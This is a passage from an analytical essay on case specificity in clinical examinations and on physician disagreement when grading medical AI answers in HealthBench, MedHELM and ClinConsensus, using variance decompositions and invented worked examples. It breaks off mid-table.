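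The analysis used one final grade per discipline, so the sources of the discipline-specific part cannot be separated, as with the residual of an examination taken once. The part specific to surgery may reflect a student's knowledge of the subject, a lenient examiner or a bad day.

The general factor is ambiguous too, because anything that raises a student's grades in every discipline contributes to it, including diligence and a confident manner. Wimmers found in another part of the thesis that students' performance before university correlated at 0.25 with their clinical performance, so some of their advantages on the wards evidently predate their clinical training.

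### Two examinations with several scores per case

A better design gives each student several scores on each case. In Wimmers and Fung (2008), *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance*, 350 third-year students each met five cases and received scores for history taking, physical examination and communication. Each score then belongs to a skill and to a case:

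score = (skill loading × skill factor) + (case loading × case factor) + error

Suppose that every score has a skill loading of 0.4 and a case loading of 0.6, and that the factors are unrelated. Skill then accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in a score, the case accounts for 36%, and 48% is error. History-taking scores on two different cases share only the skill, so they should correlate at 0.16. History-taking and communication scores on the gout case share only the case, so they should correlate at 0.36. By comparing the two kinds of correlation, the analyst can separate skill, case and error, which is impossible with one score per case.

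Wimmers and Fung compared their full model with four simpler versions. In the version that fitted best, the three skills were uncorrelated with one another, and the case factors were correlated. The skills accounted for half of the explained variance. (Their wording could also mean half as much as the cases, which would make it a third.)

This pattern is often cited as evidence for general clinical skill, but it fits poorly with a single general skill. Students who took good histories on all five cases were no more likely than others to examine patients well or communicate well. History taking, examination and communication are separate skills, each fairly steady from case to case. The correlated case factors are closer to a general ability, since students who did well overall on one case tended to do well on the others. Wimmers and Fung interpret the case factors as knowledge, which would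 mean that some students know more medicine than others.

In *Content specificity* (2008), Mattick, Dennis and colleagues applied the same kind of model to the second-year clinical skills examination at Peninsula Medical School in England. They analysed two year groups, which gives some idea of how stable the results are.

| Share of variance | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Content-specific skills | 54% | 43% |
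| Transferable skills | 13% | 16% |
| Neither | 33% | 41% |
| Transferable skills as a share of the explained part | 19% | 27% |

The models fitted less well when Mattick and colleagues removed the transferable skills from them, but the transferable part is still much smaller than the half that Wimmers and Fung found. The studies differed in their schools, years of study and stations, so there is no reason to treat any of these percentages as a constant of clinical performance.

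These results also challenge case specificity less than they may seem to. If the content factors were unrelated to one another, a transferable share of 13 to 16% would mean that scores for the same skill at two stations correlate at about 0.13 to 0.16, which is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 reported in the 1970s. Measuring one such skill with a reliability of 0.80 would take 21 to 27 stations.

The name "content-specific" implies a cause that the models do not identify. A case factor captures whatever the scores from one station have in common. That could be knowledge of the disease or, if the same person gives all the marks at a station, a good first impression that raises every mark. Similarly, a skill factor may partly reflect a rating form that the examiners use at every station.

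### Communication, history taking and diagnosis

A student can greet every patient warmly, ask open questions and explain things clearly without working out what is wrong with any of them. A general communication factor is therefore weak evidence about diagnostic reasoning.

History taking is closer to diagnostic reasoning, because a physician's questions depend partly on the diagnoses under consideration. But much of a history is routine. A student who always asks about medicines, allergies and family illness will earn marks on almost any checklist, and the Michigan State studies had already shown that thoroughness is a poor measure of expertise.

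Wimmers makes a similar distinction in *Summary and Conclusions*, where he calls diagnosis highly specific and history taking a more general skill. His evidence is a study in which undergraduates, medical students, paediatric residents and faculty physicians worked through five cases on a computer, choosing which pieces of information to see. People gathered information consistently across cases, but their diagnostic accuracy depended more on the case. However, the researchers counted how many pieces of information people chose, so some of this consistency may be a habit of asking many questions or few. Mixing undergraduates with specialists also makes any measure look more consistent.

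Of the three data sets, the clerkship grades probably come closest to measuring diagnostic reasoning. Wimmers, Kanter and colleagues (2008), in *Is clinical competence perceived differently for student daily performance on the wards*, surveyed clinical teachers, who considered competencies related to diagnosis more important for clerkship grading, and interpersonal skills, professional qualities and motivation more important for daily work. Teachers may not grade the way they say they do. If they do, the general factor in the clerkship grades is the best candidate for a general reasoning ability, but it is also the hardest to separate from diligence and examination manner in these data.

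### The commentaries of June 2008

In June 2008, *Medical Education* published the examination studies by Wimmers and Fung and by Mattick's group, with commentaries by Kreiter and Norman. The two commentators draw different conclusions from the same weak correlations.

In *A comment on the continuing impact of case specificity* (2008), Kreiter repeats the point he had made with Bergus that weak correlations between cases may reflect poor measurement. On this view, the general component of clinical skill could look small because measurement noise obscures it.

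Norman had long argued that there is little general skill. In *Problem‐solving skills, solving problems and problem‐based learning*, he defined a general skill as a strategy that applies in many situations and does not depend on specific knowledge of any of them. He found little evidence that the problem-solving skills measured in medical education met this definition. The title of his commentary *The glass is a little full – of something* (Norman, 2008) allows for a small general component but leaves its nature open.

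The Peninsula figures allow a rough check on Kreiter's explanation. If all the variance in the "neither" row were error and a perfect instrument removed it, transferable skills would account for 19% of the remaining variance in 2004 and 27% in 2005, still well below content. For skills and content to be equal, 41 of content's 54 percentage points in 2004, and 27 of its 43 in 2005, would also have to be error, of a kind that affects a whole station at once. Such error certainly exists, since a student can misread the instructions at the door or meet a harsh examiner, but it would have to be very large. Noise probably hides some of the general component but is probably not the main reason it is small.

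Norman's question about what the general component consists of is harder. It may be a reasoning ability that helps with any patient, or it may be breadth of knowledge. Suppose that students know, on average, 60% of the diseases in an examination, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between students, and that they solve a case if and only if they know the disease. Even if all the students reason equally well, a student who solves one case is slightly more likely to solve the next, because that student probably knows more diseases. The correlation between two cases is 0.10²/(0.60 × 0.40), or 0.04, about the same as between two Belgian questions from different topics.

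A general factor of that size is therefore not evidence of a general reasoning skill. The larger general factors in the skills examinations are harder to explain by breadth of knowledge alone, but those are also the factors that include communication.

Wimmers proposes telling the readings apart by testing the same models on people at different levels of expertise, with problems of varying difficulty. He suspects that people rely on general strategies when a problem is hard for them and on specific knowledge when it is familiar. If so, the general component should shrink as physicians gain experience and grow as cases get harder. If the component were only broad knowledge, there would be no obvious reason to expect this pattern.

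### Whether schools should teach general reasoning

The practical dispute is about how to use students' time. If a general reasoning skill exists and schools can teach it, a single course could improve performance on every kind of case. Otherwise, students need more cases.

Eva (2003), in *On the generality of specificity*, argues that uneven performance is not peculiar to medicine. He calls it context specificity, using the term for the finding rather than for a particular cause. When psychologists measure someone's personality in several situations, they routinely find correlations below 0.3 between situations, and the situation often predicts behaviour better than personality does. Eva concludes that many supposed traits are better described as states that depend on the circumstances.

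Eva's main example is self-assessment, which medical schools rely on when they ask students to direct their own learning. In experiments by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, people who performed better in an area also judged their own performance in it more accurately. Ana, who handles heart attacks well and gout badly, should then judge her cardiology fairly well and her rheumatology poorly, though rheumatology is where she most needs to notice the problem. Eva infers that people cannot discover their incompetence without outside guidance. He adds that learning this may be useful in every field, since students who distrust their self-assessments are more likely to seek advice.

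Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, including Norman, go further in *Critical thinking, biases and dual processing* (2020) and call generalisable thinking skills a myth. They write that educators gave up on general problem solving after the research of the 1970s, but that the idea came back around 2000 under new names such as critical thinking, reflection and the avoidance of cognitive bias.

The last of these draws on dual process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In a popular version of the theory, System 1 biases cause most diagnostic errors, and physicians can prevent them by slowing down and checking. Monteiro and colleagues dispute both claims. Lists of cognitive biases contain 30 to 130 entries, but three systematic reviews found evidence in medicine for only 24, of which seven concerned diagnosis. They also object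 to how reviewers identify biases after the event, because a reviewer who blames an error on availability bias (overestimating whatever comes easily to mind) cannot know what came easily to the physician's mind.

The evidence on preventing errors is more direct. Physicians told to be systematic and thorough took longer and made as many errors. Courses on bias made people more aware of biases but did not reduce diagnostic errors. Structured reflection, in which a physician reviews a case in set steps, did somewhat better, helping students on simple cases and residents on complex ones. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, Monteiro and colleagues, 2016) reports small but consistent benefits from strategies that reorganise knowledge.

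Monteiro and colleagues conclude from this that errors come from inadequate knowledge rather than inadequate thinking. They quote the physician Gurpreet Dhaliwal, who observed that nobody can overcome their biases and diagnose myasthenia gravis, a rare muscle disease, if they have never heard of it. They recommend practice with many mixed cases to build experience.

The case against the courses is strong, but the conclusion about the cause of errors goes further than the evidence supports. A short course may fail to improve a general ability even if people differ in it. The factor studies measure whether people differ, and the training studies measure whether teaching improves the ability, so their results are compatible.

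Knowledge also doesn't easily explain Norman's own 1985 experiment, in which residents solved a case with one actor and missed it with another. Monteiro and colleagues can answer that knowledge includes memories of past patients, and that the second actor may have brought the wrong memory to mind. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that performance is uneven even among questions about one patient. But the more broadly they define "knowledge", the harder it is to imagine a result that would count against their theory. Their advice is safer than their explanation, because practice on many cases should help whether students lack facts, examples or the ability to recall them at the right moment.

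### Whether competence is a trait at all

Lambert Schuwirth and Cees van der Vleuten took uneven performance across cases as a reason to doubt the test models. Most of those models assume a latent variable, a hidden characteristic that causes the observed scores. In a 2006 plea for new models, which Schauber and colleagues quote, they objected that this treats aspects of competence as "generic, stable and homogenous characteristics". Schuwirth added in 2009 that a model that explains so little of the variance is "at best a moderately strong model".

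Others wanted to reduce the role of statistics. Brian Hodges wrote of a "post-psychometric era", and van der Vleuten suggested in 2014 that important decisions about students could rest on professional judgement, and that expert committees could make those decisions trustworthy.

Schauber and colleagues reply that studies commonly leave 60 to 70% of the variance unexplained, and that critics have rarely asked how small that share could be. The answer depends on the model. Generalizability theory treats a score as a sum of effects, so in principle the residual could be zero. Item response theory instead treats ability as setting the chance of success. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

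chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If Ana's ability is one unit above the difficulty of a question, she has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. Her mark is still either 1 or 0, which is why the simulation by Schauber and colleagues left so much variance in the residual. A large residual is normal for a model that predicts probabilities, though it would count against one that predicted each mark with certainty.

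Schauber and colleagues point out that test models can have several dimensions, and they do not claim that one ability is enough to describe real clinicians. Their example is a visit by a patient with diabetes, in which the physician must explain the diet, prescribe a drug and understand how the drug releases insulin. One physician may have explained diets to hundreds of patients but forgotten the pharmacology, while another has the opposite profile. Their overall scores would look inconsistent, but each would be consistent within each task, and a model with three abilities would capture this.

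The factor studies support this part of the reply. Wimmers, Fung and Mattick all found that a single ability could not account for their data, which counts against the simplest test models. But they found this using separate latent variables for cases and skills. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten's objection therefore applies to models with one uniform competence but not to richer ones. The richer models still assume that each ability is stable during the examination, and no students in the three studies took the same cases twice.

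A richer model can also be harder to use. One extension of the Rasch model adds a parameter for each question, its discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. For Ana, who is one unit above the difficulty, a discrimination of 2 raises her chance of success from 73% to 88%, and a discrimination of 0.5 lowers it to 62%. This model often describes examination data better, but it gives some questions more weight than others, so two students with the same number of correct answers can get different grades. Schauber and colleagues accept that a board may prefer the simpler model because the board has to explain its decisions to the students who fail.

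Schauber and colleagues are more sceptical of replacing models with committees. Experts have little insight into how they weigh information, and formulas derived from their judgements usually predict more accurately than the experts do. They also cite a study in which experts recognised near-ideal performances fairly well but had trouble telling weak performers apart. Examination boards most need accuracy among weak candidates, because that is where the pass mark lies. A committee that sees a student on many occasions would still benefit from broad sampling, but its members could not show how each observation contributed to the decision.

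## HealthBench and the disagreement among its physician graders

Physicians also grade medical answers written by language models. Because the physicians are now the graders rather than the examinees, a small variance share for physicians no longer means what it did in the examinations. HealthBench, a standard test for comparing models that OpenAI released in May 2025, provides a large public set of such grades. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these grades and concluded that case specificity extends to the evaluation of medical AI. Their data are informative about how physicians disagree, but the parallel with case specificity is weaker than they suggest.

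### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. The user may be a member of the public or a health professional. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and chose conversations that were difficult for models. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that a language model generated most of the conversations. Others came from people trying to make models fail.

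Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, a list of criteria that a good or bad answer would meet. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and one that takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. They used HealthBench to test Google's AI summaries of search results. Across the 3,474 summaries they graded, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described things to avoid.

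The score for one conversation is

score = points of all the criteria met / sum of the positive points

Suppose a parent asks for antibiotics for a child's cold. In the invented rubric below, only the first criterion comes from HealthBench.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | met | not met |
| Lists the signs that mean the child should see a doctor | +5 | not met | not met |
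| Avoids medical jargon | +3 | met | met |
| Suggests antibiotics left over from an earlier illness | −8 | not met | met |
| Score | | 10/15 = 0.67 | −5/15 = −0.33 |

A model's overall score is its average over all conversations. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) describe limiting this average to the range from 0 to 1. A single conversation can still have a negative score (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead sets each negative score to zero before averaging. If a model scored 0.67 on one conversation and −0.33 on another, its average would be 0.17 by the usual method and 0.33 with negative scores set to zero, which hides part of the harm done by the bad answer.

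Most points reward content that an answer includes, so longer answers tend to score higher. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, trained a general-purpose model on medical material and raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points, but the gain fell to 4.6 points after they adjusted for length. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor built on real chats with clinicians, adjusts scores for length.

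Paying physicians to apply a dozen criteria to every answer from every new model would be too expensive, so OpenAI used its language model GPT-4.1 as the grader. GPT-4.1 receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and judges whether the answer meets that criterion. The choice of grader affects the score. OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0 with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and in tests by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues it scored 59.9 and 69.3 with two other models as graders.

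### The answers that several physicians graded

To check GPT-4.1 against human judgement, OpenAI had physicians grade a large sample of answers using 34 consensus criteria instead of the full rubrics. Several physicians had validated these criteria in advance. The criteria apply to many conversations and cover critical behaviour, such as telling a user with an emergency to get help.

A graded unit is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. Borgohain and Mariathas call it a "case", which could be confused with a case in a medical examination. The set has 29,511 graded units from 3,671 conversations. The 186 physicians each judged some of the units as met or not met, making 60,896 judgments in total. They marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgments and disagreed about 22.5% of the units.

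OpenAI reports the agreement between GPT-4.1 and the physicians as a macro F1 score of 0.709. F1 combines the proportion of a grader's "met" marks that are correct with the proportion of units that should be "met" that the grader finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met". It is useful because most units are "met", so a grader that marked everything as "met" would match 77% of the physicians' judgments but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

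When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 units, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, and the physicians scored 0.681 when compared with one another. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. Matching the physicians is thus a rather low standard for a grader, and Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know why.

### Variance among 60,896 judgments

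Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgment as 1 for met and 0 for not met, and fitted the model

judgment = grand mean + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

A physician who marks "met" more often than colleagues has a positive physician effect. A criterion that most answers satisfy has a positive criterion effect. The variance components are:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
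| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

The physicians here are the graders, so a physician share of 2.4% means that an answer's mark depends little on whether a strict or a lenient physician read it. That is desirable, whereas a share this low would be a problem in an examination that tests physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret these shares with terms from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies their ideas to radiation treatment for cancer, gives examples. If one oncologist always marks out a larger area for treatment than another, the difference is level noise. If they differ in how they respond to particular kinds of tumour, it is pattern noise. Occasion noise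 is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure. The parts add up as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Borgohain and Mariathas equate the 2.4% with level noise and the 81.8% with pattern noise, including occasion noise. The first is reasonable, but the 81.8% counts too much as noise because the statistical model has no term for the graded unit. They also cite a review, *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025), in which 7 of 14 studies documented pattern noise.

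### What the residual contains

Two physicians may agree completely that one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and that another does not, so each physician's marks for the two answers should differ. A statistical model with terms only for physicians and criteria puts that difference in the residual.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben, now working as graders, apply one criterion to the same 100 answers, and each marks it as met in 70 of them.

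| | Ana and Ben choose the same 70 answers | Their choices are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked as met by each | 70 | 70 |
| Answers on which they disagree | 0 | 42 |
| Physician variance | 0 | 0 |
| Residual variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Residual share of the total | 100% | 100% |

The residual is the same whether the physician graders agree about everything or only by chance, so a residual share of 81.8% does not measure how much of the variation is disagreement.

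Borgohain and Mariathas do not split the residual, but their figures allow an estimate. They report a pairwise disagreement of 0.220, which is the probability that two physicians grading the same unit give different marks. If a proportion p of all physicians would mark a unit as met, two physicians chosen at random differ with probability 2p(1−p), while the variance of physicians' marks for that unit is p(1−p), or half as much. A pairwise disagreement of 0.22 therefore implies an average within-unit variance of 0.11, which is 61% of the total variance of 0.1807.

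Of those 61 percentage points, 2.4 come from some physicians being stricter than others. The other 59 or so must be part of the residual, so about 23 points of the residual come from differences between units that physicians agree about.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general strictness | 0.0043 | 2% |
| Other disagreement about the same unit | 0.1057 | 59% |
| Differences between criteria | 0.0286 | 16% |
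| Agreed differences between units with the same criterion | 0.0420 | 23% |

So more than a quarter of what Borgohain and Mariathas call noise is probably ordinary variation in answer quality. Disagreement is still by far the largest source of variance.

The estimate assumes that the physicians who grade a unit are like a random draw from all 186, and not, for example, people who tend to think alike. It also assumes that the published disagreement rate and total variance describe the same mix of units. This is nearly true, but the rate comes from a fitted model that may weight the criteria differently. Using the raw figures (22.5% disagreement and 77.0% marked as met) raises disagreement's share of the variance from 61% to 64%.

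The calculation also assumes that physicians agree on every difference between criteria, which is its least safe assumption. Borgohain and Mariathas mention that when they added a term for how individual physicians read particular criteria, it absorbed about half of the criterion component and left the residual unchanged. If that half is disagreement about what the criteria mean, the residual contains about 31 points of agreed differences and 51 of disagreement. Total disagreement stays at 61% because it is calculated directly from how often pairs of physicians differ.

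### Features that do not explain the disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict which units physicians would disagree about, starting with the criterion. It accounted for 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical method. Some criteria are much harder to satisfy than others, but physicians don't disagree about them much more often.

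The wording of the criteria also explained little of the disagreement. Three language models classified the statements in each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement). Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative statements, but this explained about 1.2% of the variation, and the three models agreed only moderately about which statements were normative. Neither the criterion's length nor the answer's had a significant effect.

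Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the effect of wording by rewriting criteria. Five language models graded a sample of 1,000 of the physicians' units, and one of the five rewrote the criteria that the models had disagreed about most. The rewriting did not improve the models' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha changed by −0.012) or with the physicians. This makes careless wording a less likely explanation, but it is only weak evidence about whether clearer wording would help physicians on the contested units, because the graders were language models and Han and Kim left out units on which the physicians were evenly split.

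The physicians' identities also explained little of the disagreement. Seven physicians had unusual grading records, but removing their judgments lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians did not agree more when grading questions in their own specialty, but the data set does not give specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the questions each physician had graded. On average, the most common specialty accounted for only 42% of a physician's questions, so this analysis could easily have missed a real benefit of expertise.

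Disagreement also varied only modestly with the subject of the conversation. It was 20.8% in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, and no two specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Rates varied slightly more across HealthBench's themes, from 19.2% for conversations about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those in which the model should ask for more context.

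HealthBench labels each unit by theme, category and the aspect of quality that the criterion covers. Adding all these labels to the model changed the residual variance by only 0.12%. The residual's share rose from 81.8% to 87.6%, but only because the labels accounted for some of the criterion variance, which left a smaller total. The labels were unlikely to explain the residual because they mostly describe the criterion, and a label that is the same for every answer graded on one criterion cannot explain why physicians accept one of those answers and reject another.

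Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disagreement from the text. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen unit with disagreement than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Programs using simple features such as word counts scored 0.58, and those using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a long list of numbers, scored 0.485.

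These results look worse than they are, because no program could reach an AUC of 1 on these data. If half of the units were clear to every physician and the other half divided physicians two to one, two graders would disagree on 22% of all units, roughly as in HealthBench. Even a program that identified every contentious unit would have an AUC of only 0.82, because two graders would agree by chance on more than half of those units. Still, 0.58 is closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to 0.82, and the embeddings contain no usable signal.

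### Middling answers and missing information

Two features did help explain the disagreement. One is the quality of the answer, which Borgohain and Mariathas measured as the proportion of physicians' marks that were "met". Physicians disagreed most about middling answers and less about clearly good or clearly bad ones. The disagreement rate was 38.5% in the lowest-quality group, where fewer than half of the marks were "met", and 1.9% for answers that nearly everyone passed. The drop in disagreement for the very worst answers is inferred from the shape of the fitted curve.

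Some of this pattern is arithmetic. If nine in ten physicians would pass an answer, two chosen at random will differ 18% of the time, but if five in ten would, they will differ half the time. Using the same marks to measure both quality and disagreement strengthens the link further. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out the unit being analyzed. The effect remained but explained 3.0% of the variation, down from 8.3%.

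*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark in which two groups of physicians graded answers independently, shows more clearly what a middling answer looks like. Their disagreements often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to go to hospital or which patients should not take a drug. Physicians can differ on whether to give credit for a point that is only implied.

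The other useful feature is missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Uncertainty is reducible when the user left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, so that a further question could resolve it. It is irreducible when medicine has no settled answer.

| Conversation | Graded units | Units with disagreement | Odds ratio |
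|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the units with disagreement divided by those without it. They are 28.0/72.0, or 0.39, when information is missing and 13.2/86.8, or 0.15, when there is no uncertainty. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the odds ratio for missing information, which has a 95% confidence interval of 2.13 to 3.06. The interval for true medical ambiguity is 0.82 to 1.25, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

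HealthBench's physician graders do not disagree more where medicine is unsettled. They are judging whether an answer meets a criterion, not choosing a treatment, and if they all know the evidence is mixed, they can easily agree that a good answer should acknowledge this. But when a user leaves out her age or other medicines, each physician may imagine a different patient, and an answer that suits one may be dangerous for another.

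Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that this classification explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even if the conversations were better designed. But the 3.4% measures how well the classification predicts disagreement on a single unit, not how much disagreement would go away. If conversations with missing information had the same disagreement rate as those with no uncertainty, the overall rate among these 8,526 units would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, a reduction of nearly a third.

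This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, and nobody has tested this by supplying the information. The regression did not hold the criterion constant either, so physicians may have been applying more contentious criteria to the conversations with gaps. The 19.2% is also exactly the rate for HealthBench's theme on expressing uncertainty, which suggests that all of these units come from that theme. In a second set of tags, on 3,230 units, disagreement was also higher when the conversation gave too little context (35.3%) than when it gave enough (25.8%).

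### Whether the graders show case specificity

Borgohain and Mariathas present their result as an extension of the Michigan State finding that success on one case does not predict success on the next. Their data show only that physicians who differ on one unit do not differ consistently in the same direction. The data don't measure success, because there is no reference standard for whether Ana or Ben was right about an answer. They therefore cannot show that Ana grades well on one conversation and badly on another.

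The statistics do have the same form. With differences between criteria set aside, one physician's judgments of two unrelated units correlate at about 0.03, close to the 0.02 for a student's answers to questions about different patients in the Canadian examinations. Because of this low correlation, an examination board needs a great many questions to rank its candidates, whereas in HealthBench it means that most physicians are about equally strict.

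Borgohain and Mariathas's 81.8% is not directly comparable to the roughly 80% that Norman and colleagues found in Canada, although they call the two "strikingly consistent". The Canadian figure is a share of the error variance only, while by the estimate above about 23 points of the 81.8% are not error. To produce a comparable figure, the model would need a term for the answer, so that it could separate physicians' disagreement about the whole answer from their disagreement about a single criterion.

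Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar mistake when they contrast their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 for agreement between clinicians in *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models. They suggest that HealthBench's yes-or-no marks may have reduced the variance they could observe, but the 2.4% is the physicians' share of the variance, whereas the 0.43 is the answers' share. If clinicians agreed perfectly about every answer, the ICC for answers would be 1 and the physicians' share would be zero.

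A comparable figure for HealthBench requires treating the answers being graded as the source of variance. The formula in *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models as graders, is the generalizability coefficient with answers in place of clinicians and graders in place of cases.

Among answers to the same criterion, the variance estimates above are 0.042 for differences the physicians agree on and 0.106 for error. These give an ICC of 0.28 for one physician and 0.44 for the average of two, the number of clinicians behind MedHELM's figure. The two sets of physicians may therefore agree about equally well, although the tasks and rating scales are too different for the close match to mean much.

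Physicians who graded the Japanese version of HealthBench disagreed about as often as those who graded the original. Two of them independently marked one answer per conversation, using criteria written for that conversation, and gave the same mark 75.6% of the time. Their kappa was 0.51, against a little under 0.4 for the original set, because their marks were more evenly divided between met and not met, which makes chance agreement less likely. Tailoring a criterion to one conversation evidently does not remove the disagreement. The original re-grading could not show this because it covered no conversation-specific criteria, which make up about 85% of those that Agnoli and colleagues applied.

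The closest equivalent of case specificity would be stable pattern noise, for example if Ana is consistently stricter than Ben about chest pain but more lenient about gout. Detecting it requires the same physicians to grade the same units twice, which none did, so Kreiter and Bergus's objection to the examination studies also applies here. *The logic of medical reasoning* even equates context specificity with occasion noise.

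Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists who read the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time. If they are right, occasion noise would make up 28% to 56% of the disagreement, because the residual also contains the agreed differences. But borderline biopsies are a poor guide to ordinary grading, and physicians are probably more consistent about whether an answer recommends calling an ambulance.

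The data are also limited by the small number of graders per unit. Of the 29,511 units, 94.1% had exactly two, so nearly every disagreement is one against one, and we can't tell which physician holds the unusual view. Agreement between two graders is also weak evidence that a unit is clear. If 70% of all physicians would pass an answer, two chosen at random will give it the same mark 58% of the time.

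Two physicians are too few for a reliable verdict on a single unit. With variances of 0.071 for agreed differences of both kinds and 0.11 for disagreement, a reliability coefficient of 0.80 would take seven physicians per unit. However, benchmarks are usually used to estimate a model's average score, not to give reliable verdicts on single units. If a different physician grades each of 1,000 units, their random disagreements add a standard error of only about one percentage point to that average.

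Differences in strictness do not cancel in this way when one physician grades everything. A variance of 0.0043 means that the rate at which physicians mark a criterion as met has a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. If Ana graded every answer from one model and Ben every answer from another, a gap of several points between the models could come entirely from the graders, as it did between the Michigan campuses, where each teacher marked only the local students. The 2.4% is reassuring only if the organisers spread each model's answers over many physicians or have the same physicians grade all the models.

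## Language models as graders of medical answers

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its only grader because GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Several other medical benchmarks justify their graders the same way. A single agreement figure does not separate the quality of the answers from the graders' general harshness or their disagreement about which answers are better (the answer-by-grader interaction).

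### MedHELM's jury of three models

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, tested nine language models on 37 sets of medical tasks. They organised the sets under 121 kinds of medical work, from writing discharge summaries to scheduling staff, with the help of 29 clinicians. Thirteen of the sets require free-text answers, each of which a jury of three language models rates from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

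To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 31 clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions on the same three scales. The ICC was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians. An overview diagram in the paper gives the form as ICC(3,k), which is the generalizability coefficient for answers when k graders' ratings are averaged. This form excludes differences in how harshly graders rate, so a jury that rated every answer one point too high would get the same ICC. It also applies to averaged ratings, so with two clinicians per answer, 0.43 corresponds to 0.27 for one clinician.

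The difference between 0.47 and 0.43 is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 56 answers, where an ICC of 0.43 from two raters has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.67. BERTScore, a program that measures how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference answer, also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44.

Exceeding the agreement between clinicians is also a lower standard than it sounds, because errors in the clinicians' ratings reduce that agreement. Suppose a grader always gave the average rating of a very large panel of clinicians and was compared with one clinician at a time. Only the single clinician's rating would contain these errors, so the error term would halve and the coefficient would rise from 0.43 to 0.60. By that standard, the jury performs more like an ordinary clinician than like a panel.

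Bedi and colleagues also tried seven different three-model juries. The juries' scores correlated at more than 0.85 on average, and on 12 of the 13 sets all the juries ranked the same models best and worst. Some of this consistency was inevitable because the juries shared members. The individual graders still differed in harshness, with average accuracy ratings from 3.91 to 4.36. Clinicians checked only two of the 13 sets, so the jury's agreement with clinicians on the other 11 is unknown.

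### Disagreements that gather in some cases

Physicians graded far more answers for *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each graded 5,750 answers. After matching, 2,750 answers from 11 tested models remained, or 82,500 decisions per group.

The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Between two graders, neither of whom counts as correct, the F1 for "met" is

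F1 = 2 × criteria both marked "met" / (criteria the first marked "met" + criteria the second marked "met")

In the two invented cases below, the groups disagree about six of the 30 criteria, three in each direction.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups mark "met" | 12 | 24 |
| Both groups mark "not met" | 12 | 0 |
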